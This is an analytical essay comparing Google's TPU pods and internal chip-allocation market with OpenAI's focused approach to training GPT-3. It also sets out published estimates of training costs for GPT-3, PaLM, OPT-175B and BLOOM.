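In the machine Microsoft built for OpenAI, eight V100s shared a connection of 50 gigabytes a second to the rest of the machine, or about 6 gigabytes a second each. A TPU v3 chip could send its neighbours 280 gigabytes a second. This comparison overstates the pod's advantage, because data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. But most of the traffic in training can go between neighbours. For example, to average the changes from many copies of a model, each chip can add its own numbers to those it receives and pass the sum along.

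DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, saw this benefit when it trained Gopher, its largest model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that splitting the work within layers and across copies of the model added only about 10% overhead, and that DeepMind did not need the assembly-line method until a job outgrew a single pod.

| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
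|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Matrix units per chip | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | 46 | 123 | 275 |
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Links per chip, and speed of each | 4 at 62 GB/s | 4 at 70 GB/s | 6 at 50 GB/s |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Peak speed of a pod (petaflops) | 12 | 126 | 1,126 |

Each generation of TPU pod had four times as many chips as the last and was about ten times as fast. OpenAI's 10,000 V100s had a peak speed of 1,250 petaflops. A v4 pod nearly matched that, and a v3 pod had a tenth of it.

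Google's papers from 2019 give a lower peak speed for v3. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) puts a full pod at 107 petaflops, or about 105 teraflops per chip. That would fit a clock speed of about 800 MHz, so Google may have run the chips more slowly at first. The speed a training run achieves matters more than the peak.

### Slices

A job rarely gets a whole pod. The scheduling software assigns it a slice, a block of chips that it keeps until it finishes. In v2 and v3 pods the cables were fixed, so the chips in a slice had to be adjacent. A job that needed 256 chips had to wait until 256 adjacent chips were idle, even if 300 idle chips were scattered around the pod. A full-pod job could start only when no other jobs were running on the pod.

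TPU v4 removed much of this problem. Engineers wired the chips in blocks of 64, one block to a rack, and connected the blocks through switches that steer light with tiny movable mirrors. The scheduler could build a slice from any free blocks in the pod. Google could also use each block as soon as it was ready, whereas it could not use a v3 pod until engineers had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable.

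Even so, very large jobs remained hard to run. A pod had about a thousand ordinary computers, one for every four v4 chips, and a few were always out of action. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) therefore considered 3,072 chips much more practical than 4,096, because it leaves a quarter of the pod as spares. On one day in November 2022, about 61% of the slices on v4 had 192 chips or fewer, and none of any importance had more than 3,072.

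### What Google and DeepMind trained

The table lists the largest published runs. Most of the figures for the first four come from Patterson and colleagues.

| Model | Trained by | When | Chips | Days | Compute, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | September 2019 | 512 v3 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Meena | Google | December 2019 | 1,024 v3 | 30 | 0.36 |
| GShard | Google | April 2020 | 1,024 v3 | 3 | 0.04 |
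| Switch Transformer | Google | October 2020 | 1,024 v3 | 27 | 0.26 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November–December 2020 | 4,096 v3 | 38 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | by September 2021 | 1,024 v3 | 58 | 1.1 |
| PaLM | Google | by April 2022 | 6,144 v4 | one to two months (estimate) | 8 |

T5 was a general-purpose language model with 11 billion parameters, Meena and LaMDA were built for conversation, and GShard was a translation system. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and PaLM 540 billion.

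Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) wrote in *GShard* that training took four days on 2,048 TPU v3 "accelerators", twice as many as Patterson and colleagues counted. Each TPU chip has two cores, so Lepikhin and colleagues were probably counting cores. The remaining difference, between their four days and Patterson and colleagues' 3.1, hardly matters for such a small run.

LaMDA's compute is less certain. Google's paper, *LaMDA* (2022), calculates 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP from the number of chips, the 57.7 days of training and a utilisation of 56.5%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches 6 × parameters × tokens for the 137 billion parameters and 674 billion tokens in the same table. Reaching that total in 57.7 days would have required the chips to run at 88% of their peak speed, a far higher utilisation than in any other run here. The lower figure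 is more credible, and it still exceeds GPT-3's.

*Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) says PaLM used two v4 pods "with 3072 TPU v4 chips". This must mean 3,072 chips in each pod, since *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 6,144 in total. Google therefore used three-quarters of each pod, the share that leaves room for failures. The duration in the table assumes that the chips ran at 30 to 60% of their peak.

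Before PaLM, the published Google runs in the table each used at most one pod, while DeepMind used four for Gopher. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020) describes a machine of 4,096 v3 chips that Google built for a speed benchmark by linking four neighbouring pods. But one pod seems to have been the practical limit for a Google research project.

### GPT-3 on a 2019 pod

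Google had full v3 pods by July 2019, when it published benchmark results from one. That November, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, described a pod with a peak performance of more than 100 petaflops in his paper *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019).

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Meena ran on a full v3 pod in December 2019 and averaged 42.3 trillion operations a second per chip, or 34% of peak. At that speed a pod does 1,024 × 42.3 trillion = 4.33 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so

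3.14 × 10²³ ÷ 4.33 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 7.25 million seconds, or 84 days

| Assumed utilisation | Speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | One pod | Four pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in OpenAI's own GPT-3 run | 24 | 147 days | 37 days |
| 28%, as for Switch Transformer | 34 | 103 days | 26 days |
| 34%, as for Meena | 42 | 84 days | 21 days |
| 56.5%, as for LaMDA | 69 | 51 days | 13 days |

The four-pod column is optimistic because connections between pods are slower than those within them. But Gopher reached about 33% of peak performance on four pods, so the loss of speed may not have been large. At Gopher's speed, GPT-3 would have taken 22 days to train.

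The fairest estimate for 2019 is 84 days on one pod. LaMDA's 56.5% utilization reflects later software, and there is no published record of four pods training a single model that early. Twelve weeks is a long time to occupy a pod, but if Google had started in October 2019, after training T5, it would have finished in January 2020, about when Microsoft completed OpenAI's machine.

A v3 pod also had enough memory to train GPT-3, with about 33 terabytes against the 2.8 or so that training needs. Google knew how to split a model across several chips, as it had done with T5, whose parameters alone take up 44 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than one v3 chip can hold.

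Google did not lack text either. It had built C4, a large collection of web pages, for T5, and DeepMind counted 182 billion tokens in it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats.

A 2023 paper by Jouppi and colleagues at Google seems to contradict this, but its remarks about v3 apply less to a model the size of GPT-3, since both LaMDA and Gopher trained on v3. Jouppi and colleagues wrote that they had left Google's internal language models out of a comparison between v3 and v4 because v3's fixed two-dimensional grid made it hard to split large language models efficiently, and because Google did not have enough v3 chips to train them in a reasonable time. These reasons hold for something like PaLM, which is what a large model meant by then. At LaMDA's speed, one v3 pod would have needed more than 13 months to train PaLM.

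### What Google did with a pod-month

Meena is the best evidence of what Google was missing, because it used more than a third of GPT-3's compute five months before the GPT-3 paper appeared, yet had only 2.6 billion parameters, 1.5% of GPT-3's. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the model went through 61 billion tokens of training text 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens.

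By the usual rule, the same compute would have trained a model of 62 billion parameters on the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 processed. OpenAI's scaling laws, published in the same month as the Meena paper, pointed towards a larger model trained on fewer tokens. Meena's design seems to have followed from the hardware instead. Each core of a TPU v3 has 16 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers used most of it for the model's parameters, with only eight training examples on each core. That suggests that every core held a complete copy of the model, which avoids the difficulty of splitting it but limits its size to what one core can hold.

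The T5 researchers used their compute differently. They wanted to know which of the many training methods then in use worked best, so they built a baseline model with 220 million parameters and changed one thing at a time. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains that they limited each baseline run to 34 billion tokens to keep to "a reasonable computational budget". They also trained the baseline ten times to measure how much the results varied by chance.

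That was careful science, and the researchers later trained much larger versions, but most of their comparisons varied the method and kept the model size fixed. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did roughly the reverse, varying the size to find out how much a bigger model would improve performance.

### The credit market at Google Brain

Google Brain, a California research group that was one of several at Google working on AI, gave its researchers a great deal of freedom and little supervision. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models, told Latent Space that every Brain researcher received credits to buy chips in an internal market, the Brain Credit Marketplace, where prices moved with supply and demand. He said anyone who wanted to run a giant job "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

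The system was a sensible way to divide chips among people with unrelated projects, because it let researchers decide what was worth trying and discouraged waste. But nobody had the job of deciding whether one project deserved a pod for three months. Twenty people would each have had to give up their own research and the resulting papers for one person's idea. A very large order in this kind of market also pushes up the price of the remaining chips, which would have made it harder for them to buy enough.

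The cabling in TPU v3 pods made large blocks of chips harder to get. Colleagues had to give up neighboring chips in the same pod, or the scheduler had to move other jobs to make room. A researcher could save enough credits for 1,024 chips, a full pod, and still find that no pod was empty.

Luan thought Google should have given half of all its TPUs to Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. If it had, Luan believed, Google "would have destroyed us". Shazeer had been talking publicly about trillion-parameter models, and while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worrying that Google would get there first.

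Shazeer did get to work on very large models. He was one of the researchers on GShard, with 600 billion parameters, and Google went on to train Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion. Both were sparse models, which use few of their parameters for each token and so need much less compute. Google reached a trillion parameters this way without ever needing more than a month of one pod. Its internal market for chips may have encouraged this approach, since researchers who have to buy chips from their colleagues have good reason to look for ways to build large models with less compute. No one involved has given this as the reason, and sparse models were also a promising idea in their own right.

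### Checking Luan's account

In May 2026 Bloomberg interviewed several former Google researchers for an article that Advisor Perspectives republished. Two of them, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described the same system, in which each Brain researcher got credits, and chip prices rose and fell with demand. Neither mentioned 19 or 20 colleagues, so Luan is the only source for that number and probably meant it as a rough illustration.

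Goldie remembered the market more fondly. Some researchers pooled their credits, and a team could use the share of a member who was asleep or on holiday. Goldie called this "a powerful way that you could bond together and make something happen". Luan, by contrast, considered pooling very difficult. Both accounts can be true if pooling worked for a handful of people over a few weeks but not for twenty people over several months.

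Former employees also told Bloomberg that until relatively recently, models were small enough for a researcher to do meaningful work without much computing. This suggests that the market did not constrain many people at Brain in 2019, because they were not trying to run anything large enough to reach its limits.

Meena is harder to reconcile with Luan's account. Google gave that project a full pod for 30 days, and a run of GPT-3's size would have taken less than 90 days at the same speed. Perhaps the Meena team bought the time with pooled credits, or a manager granted it outside the market. Either way, Google could assign a pod to one model for a month, so the credit market would not have stopped its leaders from training a model like GPT-3 in late 2019 if they had badly wanted one.

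### How OpenAI concentrated its computing

Luan is also the main source on how OpenAI made these choices. In its early days, small groups followed their own interests, much as at other laboratories. Luan wanted to replace this with a few large bets. Managers would choose scientific results and then achieve them "at all costs", whether or not the method was new. They moved people and computing to projects that were working and closed those that were not. Luan compared the job to managing a portfolio, and said that Google lacked this ability when he was there.

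The GPT-2 paper reflects the same attitude. It described the model in about a paragraph, because the model was a standard transformer with a few changes. Luan recalled that he and Alec Radford, the researcher behind the GPT models, expected senior people in the field to hate the paper because it lacked novelty. At a laboratory where researchers compete for chips with publishable ideas, it would have been hard to get chips for a plan to do the same thing a hundred times larger.

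GPT-3's final training run took about 405 GPU-years. If OpenAI's 10,000-GPU machine was ready in late January 2020, it could supply about 3,500 GPU-years by the end of May, so the final run used about 12% of that. The rest was available for experiments, smaller models and other research. OpenAI still had to commit thousands of GPUs at once to one model for weeks, and a few managers could make that decision.

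The same run would have occupied one of Google's pods for twelve weeks. Patterson and colleagues report that Google trained T5 in Taiwan, Meena in Georgia and GShard in North Carolina, so it had v3 chips in at least three data centres by April 2020. One pod was therefore probably a small part of Google's total, which it has not published.

Google's own products also needed TPUs. In April 2019, according to Jouppi and colleagues' 2023 paper, transformers accounted for 21% of the work on TPU v3. Recommendation and ranking models, the kind used in advertising, search and YouTube, took 27%, and image models and older language models took most of the rest. By October 2022 transformers made up 57% of training on TPU v4, and large language models alone made up 31%. OpenAI had no advertising business to supply, so it had fewer reasons to refuse requests for chips.

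### Gopher and PaLM

DeepMind is a useful comparison with Brain because it used the same chips and had the same parent company, but was organised from the top down. GPT-3 became public in May 2020, and DeepMind responded within about seven months, training Gopher that November and December. Gopher used 1.7 times GPT-3's compute, and Rae and colleagues reported that it improved on the best earlier results on about 81% of the tasks they could compare. Outsiders learned of Gopher a year later, when DeepMind published the paper.

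Google took much longer. Its clear answer to GPT-3 was PaLM, which it announced in April 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. PaLM had probably finished training some months earlier, which would make the lag about 18 months. Counting only to PaLM is a little unfair to Google, because LaMDA also used more compute than GPT-3. Google had trained LaMDA by September 2021, when it published FLAN, a version of LaMDA fine-tuned to follow instructions. However, Google built LaMDA for conversation, and it was probably weaker than GPT-3 overall. PaLM was far more than a copy of GPT-3, since it used eight times the compute.

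The difference between seven months and 18 is what one would expect if Luan's explanation is right. Once GPT-3 had shown what scale could do, the laboratory where managers assigned computing could act on it quickly, while the one where researchers traded for computing could not. But this is only one comparison, and the two groups differed in other ways. DeepMind also had a head start. According to Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher who arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, DeepMind began to scale up its language models soon afterward, and GPT-3 gave the project an extra push.

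But DeepMind is also the best evidence that the credit market was not the only cause. It had the chips, managers who could assign four pods to one model, and a language model effort that began before GPT-3, yet it did not train a model of that size first. In 2019, DeepMind and Google both lacked the conviction of OpenAI's leaders that a much larger model would be worth the cost.

Luan is one of the few people who have run large language model projects at both companies. But he was at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3 and moved to Google only afterwards, so he did not see Google make its decisions in 2019. He inferred the reasons for them from the organisation he found when he arrived and from his own team's difficulties there. He also had an interest in arguing for focus. His work at OpenAI had been to make it focus, and in the same interview he argued that focused new companies, such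 as the one he had founded, would beat the established laboratories. Dai and Goldie had left Google to found companies too.

The others confirm Luan's description of the market, but this evidence makes his conclusion, that OpenAI won "simply because we took big swings and we focused", look too simple. Google's later behaviour supports a more modest version of it. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, and in 2024, according to Dai, it paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run.

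## What the training runs cost

GPT-3's final training run took about 405 GPU-years on V100s. Published estimates of its cost range from $0.7 million to $12 million, and one that includes earlier experiments is $49 million. The estimates differ mostly in what they count. An outsider would have paid a cloud company's rental price for the same chip-hours. The run cost Microsoft, which owned the machine, something closer to the value the chips lost while OpenAI used them, plus electricity. OpenAI also had to pay for experiments, failed runs and salaries before it had a model to publish.

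### The rental price

The figure most people quote is the $4.6 million that Li calculated for Lambda:

355 V100-years × 8,760 hours a year × $1.50 an hour = $4,664,700

Li rounded down; $4.7 million would be closer. The 355 years assume a speed of 28 trillion operations a second, which is double the V100's peak in 32-bit arithmetic. Li doubled the peak because the chip handles 16-bit numbers twice as fast. The V100's tensor cores are advertised as much faster still, but Li did not expect a real program to get close to that gain. OpenAI measured a slightly lower speed, at which the same $1.50 an hour gives $5.3 million.

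Li's price assumption is the weaker one because it uses the lowest rate available, which required reserving the chips for three years. Google's full price for a V100 in 2018 was about two-thirds higher. Li also assumed that training would succeed on the first run, and left out the extra cost of the fast network that GPT-3 needed.

The same method gives rough costs for OpenAI's other training runs. If GPT-2 took 30 petaflop/s-days, its final run would have cost about $44,000 at $1.50 an hour. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model comes to about $95,000, excluding pay for the contractors who wrote and ranked the answers. Of the three models, only GPT-3 had a computing bill that a small company would have struggled to pay.

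In April 2020, a month before GPT-3 appeared, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that later trained its own large language model, published price estimates in *The Cost of Training NLP Models*. It estimated that one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-2, cost $80,000 at list prices. The estimate was for a model like BERT, which takes fewer operations to train than a comparable GPT-2, so it is only a rough guide to GPT-2's cost. Trying two settings and running each ten times would have cost $1.6 million. For Google's T5, AI21 guessed well above $1.3 million for one run and perhaps $10 million for the whole project, assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones.

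### Adding a discount and a multiplier

In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher now at Epoch AI, built a model that corrects the rental price for the things Li left out:

cost = FLOP × rental price per FLOP × discount ÷ utilisation × multiplier for experiments

The rental price per FLOP is calculated for chips running at peak speed, so dividing by utilisation accounts for the time they lose. The discount factor is 1 for a customer who pays the full hourly price. It was 0.63 for a customer who committed to Google's cloud for a year, and Cottier assumed 0.3 for a laboratory that owns its chips. The multiplier covers the cost of everything except the final run.

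A worked example shows how much these terms matter. In 2022, GPT-3's arithmetic would have cost about $820,000 on A100s rented from Google, if they had run at peak speed. A leading laboratory with its own chips, 50% utilisation and as much computing for experiments as for the final run would have spent

$820,000 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5 × 2 ≈ $1 million

A small team with a one-year rental contract, 30% utilisation and a multiplier of five would have spent

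$820,000 × 0.63 ÷ 0.3 × 5 ≈ $8.6 million

Both would have trained the same model on the same type of chip.

Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that Meta's final run for OPT-175B cost $1.7 million. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimated totals were $49 million for GPT-3 ($15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B ($4 million to $10 million).

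The multiplier was mostly a judgement. Cottier's central value was three, partly because a researcher at an AI company said that preliminary work almost certainly takes at least as much computing as the final run. The same person would not have been shocked by ten times as much for a team learning from scratch. The $49 million figure is higher than three times $12 million, or $36 million, probably because it is the average of a simulation in which a few very expensive cases pull the average up. If so, half of the simulated totals were below about $40 million.

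The $12 million figure is probably too high. Divided by the 3.55 million GPU-hours implied by OpenAI's measured speed, it comes to $3.38 an hour, well above Google's full price for a V100. OpenAI was Microsoft's partner and had rented at a steep discount before, so it is unlikely to have paid more than an ordinary customer. The bottom of Cottier's interval, $5 million, comes to $1.41 an hour, which is much more plausible.

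### The value a run uses up

A company that owns its chips pays for them once and uses them for years, so the amortised cost of a run is the share of the purchase price assigned to that run. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI used the simplest method, spreading the price of each chip evenly over two years. This put the cost of GPT-3 at $1.1 million, or $0.52 per GPU-hour compared with Lambda's $1.50. A variant that used the average price of all GPUs, including the cheaper ones sold to gamers, gave $0.7 million.

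Epoch AI also assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, but OpenAI managed just under 20%. Correcting this raises the $1.1 million figure to about $1.8 million. Epoch AI listed the likely errors in both directions, compared its results with other people's, and guessed that true costs were about double its estimates, with a 90% range of 0.4 to 10 times.

A year later, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made a more careful estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They added the rest of the server and the network to the price of the chip, and let the value of the hardware fall gradually as better chips came out. GPUs were improving so fast that an old one lost about 28% of its value each year.

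For GPT-3, the calculation goes like this. A V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018. Multiplying by 1.69 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network gives about $23,800 per installed GPU. By March 2020, roughly when OpenAI would have started training under the study's usual assumptions, depreciation had cut that to about $13,700. A year of use then costs 32% of the remaining value, or $4,400 (32% and not 28% because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line). So

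405 GPU-years × $4,400 ≈ $1.8 million

That agrees with the corrected figure from 2023. Electricity adds only $167,000, which Epoch AI calculated by pricing GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours at 13 cents a kilowatt-hour. The run therefore used up about $2 million of hardware and power. Cottier and colleagues regard their estimates for GPU-trained models as accurate to within a factor of three or four, so the cost could be anywhere from about $0.6 million to $8 million.

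The choice of depreciation rate has a modest effect on the cost estimates. Varying it across the plausible range lowered them by 15% or raised them by 10% on average. A faster rate means that the run uses up more of the chip's value, but also that the chip was worth less when the run began.

The study's amortised costs leave out the data-centre building, the people who maintain it and the interest on any loan to buy the hardware. They also count only the value the hardware lost during the run, although it loses value when it is idle or doing other work too. By the same formula, the 10,000 GPUs in the machine Microsoft built for OpenAI together lost about $3.7 million of value a month.

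Buying that many GPUs, with servers and network, would have cost about $240 million at 2018 prices, though Microsoft surely paid less. GPT-3's final run used up less than 1% of that value, or about $2 million. But to train it, OpenAI still needed either a partner as rich as Microsoft or a cloud company willing to rent it thousands of connected GPUs for a month or two. Cottier and colleagues found the same pattern for other large models, whose hardware typically cost ten to a hundred times the value that the final run used up.

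### Experiments and salaries

To estimate the cost of developing a model, the 2024 study multiplied the computing used in the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a middle value of 2.2. There is some concrete evidence for this factor, though it is thin. Meta's team put the total for OPT-175B at roughly twice the cost of the largest run. The international group of researchers that trained BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, in 2022 used about 63% of its computing on smaller models. GPT-3's smaller versions added only 14% to the computing, but according to the study, unpublished experiments and failures almost certainly took more.

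This brings GPT-3's hardware cost over the whole project to $4 million. For the four models the study examined (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. At those shares, GPT-3 would have cost $6 million to $9 million to develop.

Staff costs are the least reliable part of the GPT-3 estimate. Cottier and colleagues assumed that each of the 25 people they counted had spent about a fifth of their time on the model. They based pay of around $330,000 a year, including shares, on data for Google engineers and AI researchers generally, and warned that this figure might be badly off for OpenAI in its early years. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million a year at first, according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). But few of its employees can have earned that much, because OpenAI spent $15.8 million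 on its whole staff in 2017.

The study covered 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It found that the amortised cost of a final training run, including energy, had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Rental prices gave a rate of 2.5. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate, raised the growth rate to about 3. At 2.4 times a year, spending on the largest runs would have grown about fourteenfold between 2019 and 2022. Accelerators made up 44% of these costs on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%.

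### Checking the estimates against real bills

For two models of GPT-3's size, the developers published figures close to the actual training cost. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training on a cluster that cost about $2,500 an hour, or about $1.98 million in total. The 2024 study's methods underestimated this cost, giving $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortised.

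The only published cost for BLOOM is about $3 million for the whole project. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, and the same share of the money would be about $1.2 million. That falls between the study's estimates of $2 million at rental prices and $0.8 million amortised.

The amortised estimate was too low for both models, by about a third for BLOOM and almost two-thirds for OPT-175B, while the rental estimate was too high for one and too low for the other. Two models are a small sample, and BLOOM's figure depends on dividing a grant by energy use. If GPT-3 followed the same pattern, its final run cost between $2 million and $5 million. The actual charge depended on the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, which neither company has published.

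Training prices fell quickly after GPT-3. Cottier's 2022 estimates put GPT-3's cost at seven times that of OPT-175B, but the ratio is about 2.7 when calculated from Meta's logbook and the $5.3 million rental price for GPT-3. The amortised figures give the same ratio. In March 2022 DeepMind published revised scaling laws that allowed further savings by favouring smaller models trained on more text. Cottier calculated from these laws that a model with 15 billion parameters could reach GPT-3's loss with a third of the computing, for about $0.3 million on a laboratory's own chips or $1 million on rented ones. These estimates are for a rough equivalent of GPT-3, since models with equal loss may perform differently on some tasks.

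### What Google's runs cost

Estimates for Google's PaLM vary even more. Epoch AI collected three from other people: $17 million, based on chip time at Google's public TPU price; $23.1 million, based on total FLOP at a rental price per FLOP; and $9.2 million, based on using A100s at Lambda's price instead of TPUs. Epoch AI's own amortised estimate was $3.2 million.

The rental figures overstate what Google paid. Customers who committed for three years got 55% off the TPU price, which cuts the $23.1 million to $10.4 million, and Google presumably still made a profit at that price. Google's cost per TPU is not public. Cottier and colleagues put it at about $5,000 by averaging a low estimate of manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable GPU. For the TPU v4, those two numbers were $2,200 and $12,100, so the average could be far off.

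If each chip cost Google $5,000, the 2024 study's formula gives a hardware cost of about $60,000 for T5's largest run, which used 512 chips for 20 days. That is a twentieth of AI21's list-price estimate. Even if the true figure was five times as high, chip costs would have done little to limit what Google's researchers could train in 2019. Google had spent a lot of money designing several generations of TPUs, but another training run did not add to that expense.

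In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The method that gives a cost of $0.7 million for GPT-3 gives $1.5 million for AlphaGo Zero. No run that Epoch AI looked at cost more by this method until late 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model that cost $2.1 million. The method understates GPT-3's cost, as the correction for utilisation showed, but DeepMind had still spent a comparable amount on one program more than two years before OpenAI trained GPT-3. At public rental prices, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $35 million.

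### The estimates side by side

The table gives 90% intervals in brackets where the estimate came with one.

| Model | What the estimate counts | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | final run, rented at $1.50 an hour | about $44,000 | Li's price, 30 petaflop/s-days |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model like BERT | one run, list price | $80,000 | *The Cost of Training NLP Models* |
| the same model | 20 runs, list price | $1.6 million | *The Cost of Training NLP Models* |
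| T5 | one run, list price | above $1.3 million | *The Cost of Training NLP Models* |
| T5 | whole project, list price | perhaps $10 million | *The Cost of Training NLP Models* |
| T5 | one run, value of hardware used up | about $60,000 | formula of the 2024 study |
| GPT-3 | final run, chips only, average GPU price | $0.7 million | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3 | final run, chips only, V100 price | $1.1 million | Epoch AI |
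| GPT-3 | final run, value of hardware used up | about $1.8 million | formula of the 2024 study |
| GPT-3 | final run, rented at $1.50 an hour | $4.6 million | Li |
| GPT-3 | the same, at the measured speed | $5.3 million | Li's price |
| GPT-3 | final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | Cottier's 2022 model |
| GPT-3 | hardware for the whole project | $4 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | all computing, with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | Cottier's 2022 model |
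| InstructGPT | extra training, rented at $1.50 an hour | about $95,000 | Li's price |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | final run, chips only | $2.1 million or $3.0 million | Epoch AI |
| PaLM | final run, chips only | $3.2 million | Epoch AI |
| PaLM | final run, rented | $9.2, $17 or $23.1 million | others, collected by Epoch AI |
| OPT-175B | final run, hardware and energy used up | $0.7 million | Cottier and colleagues |
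| OPT-175B | final run, rented | $1.5 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| OPT-175B | final run | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) | Cottier's 2022 model |
| OPT-175B | final run, from the logbook | $1.98 million | Meta |
| OPT-175B | all computing, with experiments | $6 million ($4–10 million) | Cottier's 2022 model |
| BLOOM | final run, hardware and energy used up | $0.8 million | Cottier and colleagues |
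| BLOOM | final run, rented | $2 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| BLOOM | final run, as a share of the project's cost | $1.2 million | Cottier and colleagues |

The lowest and highest estimates for GPT-3 based on the V100's own price, $1.1 million and $49 million, differ by a factor of about 45. This gap is the product of three differences. The price per GPU-hour, $0.52 against $3.38, accounts for a factor of 6.5. Epoch AI's optimistic assumption about utilisation, which lowers its number of GPU-hours, accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of four comes from including the cost of experiments in the higher estimate. OpenAI reported how much arithmetic the run took, so uncertainty about that did not contribute to the gap.

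### The run that OpenAI did not repeat

OpenAI's researchers wrote that it was "not feasible" to retrain GPT-3 after the bug that left test questions in its training text. OpenAI could have found the money, since a second run would have cost about $5 million by Li's estimate, or half a percent of Microsoft's investment. But the run would also have tied up thousands of GPUs for weeks, and OpenAI had little to gain from it. Li explains that the researchers made clean versions of their tests by removing every question that shared 13 words in a row with the training text, and scores on most of the tests barely changed. The researchers probably meant that a clean model was not worth the expense of a second run, whereas they would simply have repeated an ordinary experiment.

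### OpenAI's bill for 2022

By the time it released ChatGPT, OpenAI was spending far more than any estimate of GPT-3's cost. Documents that Kahn saw contained a projection for 2022, in which staff would cost the company $89.31 million, computing and data $416.45 million, and everything else $38.75 million. They put its revenue for the year at just under $30 million and its net loss at $544.5 million, excluding employee stock options. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment.

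The projected figures are not quite consistent. The three kinds of expense add up to $544.5 million, so whoever prepared the projection seems not to have subtracted the revenue, and the loss should have been about $515 million. Fortune (2023) later reported that OpenAI's losses had doubled to around $540 million in 2022, but that figure may have come from the same projection. Computing and data made up about three-quarters of the projected spending and cost almost fourteen times as much as OpenAI's cloud bill for 2018.

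Most of the $416 million was not spent on any one final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, used up $40 million of hardware and energy in its final run and $90 million of hardware over its whole development. Doubling these figures to bring them closer to rental prices would still leave more than half of the total for other work. OpenAI was also training GPT-3.5, building the image generator DALL-E 2 and running its models for paying customers. ChatGPT can have added little, because it came out on 30 November. Sam Altman said that each chat cost a few cents, so a million chats a day would have added one or two million dollars by the end of the year.

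The documents do not show how OpenAI valued computing that Microsoft supplied as credits. If it used list prices, the cost to Microsoft was much lower than $416 million. But even a quarter of that would have been twice OpenAI's income in 2018, the last full year before Microsoft invested.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, more than sixty times the amount projected for 2022, according to the audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

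## What groups with less money or other hardware achieved

If GPT-3's final training run cost between $2 million and $5 million, many organisations could have paid for one like it. Only about a dozen had trained a comparable model by September 2022, and most finished a year or more after the GPT-3 paper. Their budgets, chips and staff differed widely, so comparing them is a rough way to test what stopped other organisations from doing the same.

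### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta set out to build a model with as many parameters as GPT-3 and roughly the same performance. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report training it on 992 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s. Meta rented these chips, which is surprising for a company of its size. According to Microsoft's *Meta selects Azure as strategic cloud provider to advance AI innovation*, the run took place on Azure. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, it lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Azure had only just made that version of the chip available to customers. In 2019 OpenAI had needed a partnership and a specially built machine, but by late 2021 a paying customer could get better chips and a faster network. Meta's cluster had only a tenth as many GPUs as OpenAI's, however.

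Meta also published the team's 114-page logbook of the run. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts during it caused by hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They swapped out more than 100 servers in two months, although the run used only 124 at a time. From the number of swaps, the team estimated that the system had also restarted itself at least 70 times.

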